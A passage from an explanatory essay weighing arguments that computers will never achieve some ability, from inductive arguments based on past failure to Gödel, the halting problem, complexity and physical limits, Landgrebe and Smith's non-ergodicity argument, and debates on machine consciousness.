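An optimist can use the same fact to argue the opposite. Minsky's *Why People Think Computers Can't* contrasts blind trial and error, which could eventually find anything but might take "a million billion trillion years", with programs that use advice about what to try. These programs look for a difference between the present situation and the goal, then apply a method known to reduce that kind of difference. If engineers can search this way, they may need far fewer attempts than evolution did.

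The sceptic's version also assumes that engineers design every detail. Turing wanted his definition of a machine to include one that works even though its makers cannot properly describe how, "because they have applied a method which is largely experimental". Today's neural networks fit this description well, because nobody chooses their billions of connection strengths individually. Engineers can therefore sometimes produce an ability without understanding it. They still have to find a training method that works, and for some abilities they may not find one.

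Another difference is that evolution continues whether or not anyone wants it to, while work on computers needs money, electricity and people who care about the result. This dependence may explain why computers never do something, but not why they would be unable to do it.

Dreyfus argued that digital computers cannot tolerate ambiguity as people do. If that were true and no other method could produce the same behaviour, there would be reason to expect all later computers to fail too. His mistake about chess shows how hard it is to rule out other methods.

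### Who has to show the difference

Juthe warns that people can answer any parallel by saying "that's not the same thing". He cites a Swedish newspaper editorial against wider powers to monitor the internet. It asked those who thought privacy mattered only to criminals why they locked the lavatory door. A supporter of monitoring could easily reply that lavatories have nothing to do with the internet.

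Juthe suggests treating the lavatory as a counterexample to a general premise, such as "Whoever has nothing to hide should not object to being watched." A supporter of monitoring then has to find a new premise that permits it but still lets people lock the lavatory door, and state which features of the two cases matter.

The history of life refutes the premise "What a kind of thing has not done for a long time, it will never do", so people who rely on the record of computers need a different one. They might say "What computers of every design have failed to do, despite serious attempts with ample memory, they will never do." This premise makes it clear what evidence to look for. It is also much narrower, and for many of the abilities people deny to computers, there is no record of failure under those conditions.

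This burden reasonably falls on the person who says "never", because that person is making the claim. But people can shift a burden of proof by rewording the question. Juthe illustrates this with a dispute about whether anything exists besides matter. Someone who believes that only matter exists may say that others are adding a claim and must defend it. The others can answer that "nothing but matter exists" also adds to what both sides agree on.

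A similar exchange took place in AI. Dreyfus quotes Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited a 1963 collection of papers on AI, as saying that nobody had offered evidence or proof of "an insurmountable hurdle" on the way to human intelligence, and that they saw no reason to suppose researchers would never reach it. A sceptic could reply that nobody had proved they would. Both remarks were true, but neither was evidence that AI would succeed or fail. When neither side can prove its case, the sensible response is to remain uncertain.

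### The first-step fallacy

The optimistic argument "Progress has continued, so X will come" has much the same form as "X has not come, so it never will", and cases where it fails are just as easy to find. Optimists therefore also need to show a relevant difference between AI and those cases.

Dreyfus used refutation by logical analogy against two optimists, Feigenbaum and Feldman. He rewrote a passage of theirs as though a fifteenth-century alchemist had written it, replacing their scale of intelligence with a scale of substances and their goal of human intelligence with the philosopher's stone, which was supposed to turn any element into any other. The alchemist could say, as truthfully as they did, that nobody had demonstrated an insurmountable hurdle.

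The parallel with alchemy shows that a lack of known obstacles is no reason to expect present methods to succeed. It would fail as an argument that AI is impossible, because changing one element into another turned out to be possible.

The first-step fallacy is the mistake of treating early success as a sign that the same approach will reach the final goal. Dreyfus later credited the name to Bar-Hillel. Feigenbaum and Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus answered that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress towards flight to the moon. The climber is closer, by perhaps 20 metres out of 384,000 kilometres, but trees only grow so tall, and climbing a taller one doesn't teach anyone how to build a rocket.

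People landed on the moon four years after Dreyfus compared progress in AI to climbing a tree to reach it. More climbing would not have got anyone there, but it would have been wrong to conclude from this that nobody ever would.

Bar-Hillel had seen the fallacy in machine translation, where success with the simplest problems in the first year convinced many researchers that a working system was close.

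Counting solved problems can greatly overstate progress. Suppose a goal requires solving 100 problems, each takes 10 per cent more work than the one before, and researchers start with the easiest. After solving 50, they have done less than 1 per cent of the total work. After solving 90, they have done 39 per cent.

Early progress is sometimes a reliable guide to later progress. In Kurzweil's example of the human genome, most of the remaining work was the same kind biochemists had already done, and their methods were getting faster. Translation was different because the remaining problems required general knowledge that the early programs did not have.

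Dreyfus thought researchers should have asked whether progress was slowing gradually, as acceleration gets harder for an object approaching the speed of light, or whether there was a gap that their methods could not cross. He concluded that there was a gap and that it was near. An optimist who cites a trend today has to answer the same question by saying what the next steps are and why the methods that achieved the earlier steps should also work for the next ones.

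### Why a forecast with a date is easier to defend

Hopeful and doubtful extrapolations are equally weak when they reach equally far. Laplace's rule illustrates this because it makes no distinction between a run of failures and a run of successes. Suppose that computers have failed at X for fifty years, and that over the same period some measure of their performance has risen every year. The rule gives the same chance that either run will continue without a break:

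| Further years | Chance that the run continues |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 91% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 500 | 9% |
| For ever | 0 |

The zero comes from the rule's assumptions, but the other rows show how quickly confidence should fall as a forecast reaches further ahead. Someone who needs a trend to last only five more years is in a much better position than someone who needs a failure to last for ever. A sceptic who says "not in the next five years" is likewise in a better position than an optimist who needs fifty more years of unbroken progress, and the optimist also has to show that the measure is related to X.

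The scope of the claim matters as well as the date. Turing asked whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well in his test, not whether all digital computers, or those available in 1950, would. One such machine would make the answer yes. A single example can't establish the optimist's claim that computers will eventually do *everything*, and Turing's own theorem refutes it.

"Some day" is easier to defend than "everything", but it is very vague. A forecast with a date can be tested sooner, as the history of machines that read print shows. In August 1957 the linguist Erwin Reifler expected a device that could read a whole page at a glance in about two years. Bar-Hillel, who collected failed predictions, quoted this one in 1959 and reported that the best estimates he knew of for a reliable and versatile reader were now five years. In 1963 Oettinger expected such machines to handle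 only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript, for the foreseeable future. Moravec dates good programs for reading print to the end of the 1980s. Both of the dated forecasts had failed by 1965, when Dreyfus used them to argue that the field was too optimistic. If someone had said "never" in 1957, nobody could have shown that it was wrong for about thirty years.

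## What else could show that computers will never do something

A proof showed that squaring the circle is impossible, and a law of nature showed the same for perpetual motion, after centuries of failed attempts had settled neither question. People who say that computers will never do something can also use arguments that don't depend on how long computers have failed. They have offered mathematical proofs, limits on computing power, an argument that nobody can model the brain, and doubts about whether a machine can feel. Most of these arguments rule out much less than people think.

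### The halting problem

The clearest example of something computers will never do is to always answer correctly, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. Turing published a proof of this in 1936. Running the program is not enough, because a program that has not stopped after a year may still stop tomorrow.

Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, sketches the proof that no such checker can exist. In a simplified form, it goes like this:

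1. Suppose someone has written a checker, H, that always answers and is always right.
2. Use H to build another program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it asks H whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H answers "stops", D runs for ever. If H answers "runs for ever", D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. If H answers "stops", D runs for ever. If H answers "runs for ever", D stops.
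4. H is wrong either way, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

The proof relies only on H being a program, so it applies to every program on every computer, including computers nobody has built.

The proof that the halting problem is unsolvable rules out only a checker that can tell whether any given program will stop. A checker can still be right about many programs, and it can avoid ever being wrong by sometimes answering "don't know". People have no general method either. For example, a short program could test the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach suggested in 1742 that there is no such number, and mathematicians still don't know whether the program would stop.

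### Lucas, Penrose and human minds

To show that people can do something no machine can, a critic has to show that people don't share the machine's limits. The philosopher John Lucas tried this in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in 1989.

They relied on a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G, which amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that it had proved G, which is the opposite of G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which means G is true.

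Lucas argued that every computer is a formal system in physical form, so for each consistent computer there is a sentence that it cannot prove but that people can see is true. He concluded that no computer is a complete model of the mind.

The usual objection is that people know only that *if* the system is consistent, G is true. Nobody could easily check the consistency of a machine with all the abilities of a mathematician, and Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Rapaport adds that a different computer could prove that the first one cannot prove G, and could recognise that G is true. He reports that most logicians think Lucas and Penrose are wrong.

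Turing answered a version of the argument eleven years before Lucas published his. He accepted that every machine has questions it cannot answer correctly, but pointed out that people had only stated, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who finds a question one machine cannot answer correctly has beaten only that machine.

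In a 1951 lecture that Rapaport quotes, Turing suggested that mathematicians make mistakes because they sometimes come up with entirely new methods. A machine that took similar risks would sometimes contradict itself. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, so it would not show that there is a truth such a machine could never state.

### Accurate and trusted systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use similar mathematics but do not claim that people surpass every machine. They prove that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

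- It is accurate, meaning that every answer it gives is correct, although it may say "don't know".
- Some group of people trust it, meaning that they assume it is accurate.
- It reasons at human level, meaning that it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest version of the proof, a program queries the AI system about whether that same program always stops. If the system answers "yes", the program runs for ever, and otherwise it stops at once. An accurate system cannot answer "yes", because that would make the answer false, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the system to be accurate can work this out in a few lines, but the system itself can never give the right answer.

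Engineers could train a new system to handle this program, but someone could then write another program that uses the new system to predict its own behaviour. Allowing some error does not help much either. If the system gives probabilities within 25 percentage points of the truth, it will still always abstain on some program that provably stops at least 99 per cent of the time.

The result depends on a very demanding definition of human-level reasoning, under which failing on one problem disqualifies a system. A person can fail in much the same way. Suppose someone who never makes a false statement is asked, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so they must stay silent. An onlooker who trusts them can work this out and correctly say that they will not answer "no".

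Panigrahy and Sharan describe their result as worst-case and accept that an accurate, trusted system could solve a vast number of other problems. Their main theorem does not cover a system that sometimes makes mistakes, as people do.

### Does it have to be a proof?

According to Rapaport, only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition, such as reasoning or using language, is not computable, because computability is a mathematical property. Writing a program that does a task shows that the task is computable. To show that it is not, one usually assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction. One does not show it "by failing to find a computer program for it," he writes. Experts accept the proof that the halting problem is not computable, but nobody has given a proof about cognition that they accept in the same way, so he sees no logical reason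 to think that AI will fail.

If he is right, past failures cannot prove that no possible program could do a task, though they can make it more probable that computers will never do it.

Rapaport also points out that "cognition" is a vague term, while a mathematical proof needs exact definitions. So there may be a barrier that sceptics haven't proved because nobody has defined the ability precisely enough. He admits that a proof may still be found. The failure to find one so far deserves the same caution as computers' past failures.

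The same caution applies to a statement in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). They see no "fundamental blockers" that would limit AI to human-level abilities under the current approach, broadly interpreted, and they use this as an assumption for planning safety work. That is reasonable, because planners have to prepare for anything that might well happen, but it isn't evidence that AI will exceed human-level abilities.

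### Problems that grow faster than computers

Some problems are computable but take far too long. Walsh argues that even exponential improvement in computers cannot keep up with them. In the travelling salesperson problem, for example, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With *n* cities, the number of possible trips is

*(n − 1) × (n − 2) × … × 2 × 1 / 2*

The table shows how long the supercomputer El Capitan would need to check them all if it could check one trip with each calculation.

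| Cities | Possible round trips | Time to check them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 0.03 seconds |
| 25 | 3 × 10²³ | 2 days |
| 30 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 80,000 years |

If computers doubled in speed every two years, they would be about 1,000 times as fast after twenty years, but 30 cities would still take 80 years. Adding one more city would multiply the work by 30, which would take about another ten years of progress to offset.

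However, a program can find the shortest route without checking every one. In 2006, researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest. Their program ruled out nearly all the alternatives without examining them one by one.

This problem is NP-hard, and computer scientists regard such problems as intractable, according to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024). They believe that no program can solve every large case quickly, but nobody has proved this. Unlike the halting proof, it depends on the unsolved question of whether two classes of problem, P and NP, are the same.

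Walsh accepts that many results about how hard problems are concern only the worst cases, and that much of AI uses heuristics, methods that usually work well but are not guaranteed to. He thinks heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman machine could not solve some classes of problems well. But people have no quick way to solve the worst cases either, so these limits do not distinguish what people can do from what machines can do.

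In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved something much more relevant, that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) replies that the same proof would make it intractable to learn to classify photographs like those in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Neural networks have been learning to do this well since 2012, so the proof must contain a mistake.

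The reply also identifies two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" exactly and account for a learning system's inductive biases, its built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Learning arbitrary patterns may be hopeless, but a system whose biases suit the patterns in human behaviour has a much easier task.

### Physical limits

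Physics limits how much any computer can do. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd derived such limits from the speed of light, quantum mechanics and gravity. A kilogram of matter can carry out at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, and only if all its mass is used as energy for computing. El Capitan, which weighs far more than a kilogram, does about 2 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second. If speeds doubled every two years, closing the gap would take more than 200 years. Lloyd did not promise that computers would reach the limit, and he called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature".

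Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, derived a limit from the accelerating expansion of the universe. Distant matter will eventually move out of reach, so any civilisation can process only a finite amount of information. They calculated that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years. That limit is high, since doubling every 18 months for 600 years would make computers about 10¹²⁰ times as powerful.

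Such a limit does rule out some ways of doing a task. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess, so no machine will ever play by examining them all. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining only a tiny fraction of them.

Limits on speed and memory cannot rule out computers doing what people already do, because the human brain does it with about 1.4 kilograms of tissue and about 20 watts of power. Based on Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing power, the supercomputer El Capitan is already about 18,000 times as powerful as a brain. A physical argument against human-level AI would have to show that the brain relies on some process whose results a digital computer cannot reproduce.

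Physics also rules out some abilities for both computers and people. Walsh mentions one, knowing exactly when a radioactive atom will decay.

### Whether anyone can model the brain

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that no computer will ever equal human intelligence. They say that human intelligence is an ability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them operate inside a computer. They also assume that computers can only run mathematical models. They say their argument does not depend on computing speed or hardware.

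In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith explain the difficulty in terms of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over a long time in one case is the same as the average over many cases at once. They borrow an example of a process that is not ergodic from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The two averages are:

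- *Across many players: (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, a gain of 5 per cent a round*
- *For one player over time: √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95, a loss of about 5 per cent a round*

If everyone starts with £100, the average wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,000, but the typical player has about 50 pence. Only about 14 per cent of players end up ahead, and a few enormous winners pull up the average. Anyone who used the average to predict a single player's final wealth would usually be badly wrong.

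Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning as follows:

1. A system that learns from past data has a guarantee of doing well on new data only if both come from the same distribution.
2. People and their surroundings are complex, non-ergodic systems, so the new data will not come from the distribution that produced the old.
3. Good results on past data therefore guarantee nothing about future performance.
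4. So machines cannot acquire human intelligence by learning from data.

The conclusion does not follow, because a system can succeed without any guarantee that it will. People have no guarantee that what they have learned will work tomorrow, but they usually manage. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. As materialists, they accept that a physical system can do this, so they still need to explain why a computer could not.

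Non-ergodicity alone does not show that computers will never do something, since a few lines of code can simulate the gamble, which is non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the gamble is much simpler than real complex systems, which lack the regular, recurring patterns that a model needs. But human behaviour contains many such patterns. Landgrebe and Smith agree, for instance, that language models produce mostly correct syntax.

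Even if nobody can model the brain, someone may be able to build a machine that does the same tasks. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without modelling his brain. Rapaport argues that AI has to show only that a computer can produce the results of human thought, even if it uses a different method. Landgrebe and Smith think that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system, because intoxication or partial brain damage is enough to impair that behaviour. This is good evidence about what brains need, but it doesn't show that machines need the same things, just as the poor flight of a bird with damaged feathers doesn't show that aeroplanes need feathers.

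Landgrebe and Smith make a better case against two arguments for AI. The first is that a computer could simulate the brain because the brain is a physical system. They reply that someone would first have to measure the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can do. The second relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it.

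Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain could not predict an open environment. That may be true, but a machine can be intelligent without making such predictions. For example, an exact simulation of a person solving a crossword would solve the crossword.

In a later paper, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), Rapaport concludes that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques. He adds that a perfect model may be unnecessary and even unhelpful. If he is right, their argument does not prove that AGI will never be possible. It is also about general intelligence, so it would not show which particular tasks machines will fail at.

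### Feeling and understanding

X may also be an inner state, such as feeling pain or being in love. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes access consciousness, which makes information available for reasoning and action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience. We can test for access consciousness by watching what a system does, but it is much less clear whether its behaviour can reveal phenomenal consciousness.

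Rapaport describes a computer with a pressure sensor that greets its user warmly until the user hits it. It then becomes curt, and the next day it displays the message "You hit me yesterday. That hurt!" Such a machine would be easy to build, and few people would accept the message as proof of pain. A lack of response is not reliable evidence of a lack of awareness either. Rapaport quotes a news report on completely unresponsive hospital patients, about 15 per cent of whom showed brain activity when given spoken commands.

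If a machine could behave the same way with or without feelings, its behaviour is no evidence of whether it has them (the likelihood ratio is about 1). In that case, fifty years of computing cannot support the claim that no computer has ever felt anything, because nobody has observed this. A computer that wrote moving love letters would not refute the claim either.

Someone who says that computers will never feel or understand needs a theory of what feeling or understanding requires. In 1980 John Searle tried to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but follows English instructions for answering written questions in Chinese. The answers pass for a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, similarly write that language models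 compute the most likely output and "do not know anything".

A common reply to Searle is that the person is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the person and the instructions together understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about this. But Searle's example assumes a program that answers every question well, so it doesn't show any limit on what a computer can do.

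Turing thought that if we demand certainty, the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same is true of other people, so we adopt the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He suggested questioning a machine about a sonnet it had written, for example by asking whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". This is a good test of understanding, if understanding means being able to explain and defend what one has written, but a weaker test of feeling. Turing agreed that there is some mystery about consciousness.

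### Failures that a theory predicted

A theory of why computers cannot do X can also make their failures stronger evidence if someone uses it to predict those failures in advance. Suppose a theory implies that the next generation of machines will fail at ten specific tasks, while people who reject it give the machines an even chance at each. If the tasks are independent and the machines fail at all ten, the likelihood ratio in favour of the theory is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This would raise the theory's probability from 10 per cent to more than 99 per cent, whereas it might take hundreds of thousands of years for a record of failure alone to have the same effect.

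The ratio would be only 2 if the tasks were so alike that machines would either succeed at all ten or fail at all ten. It would be close to 1 if someone chose the tasks after seeing the results, because ten failures are easy to find whether or not the theory is true.

The failures must also be ones that other explanations, such as too little memory, do not predict. The theory should also predict which similar tasks machines will succeed at, since anyone can predict that machines will fail at every hard task.

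Such predictions are risky. Deep Blue's victory counted against both Dreyfus's forecast about chess and his theory of what digital computers lack. Landgrebe and Smith have taken a similar risk by predicting that machines will fail tests that are constantly renewed. If machines kept failing such tests while improving at everything else, that would be much better evidence for their theory than the fifty years of failure that came before it.
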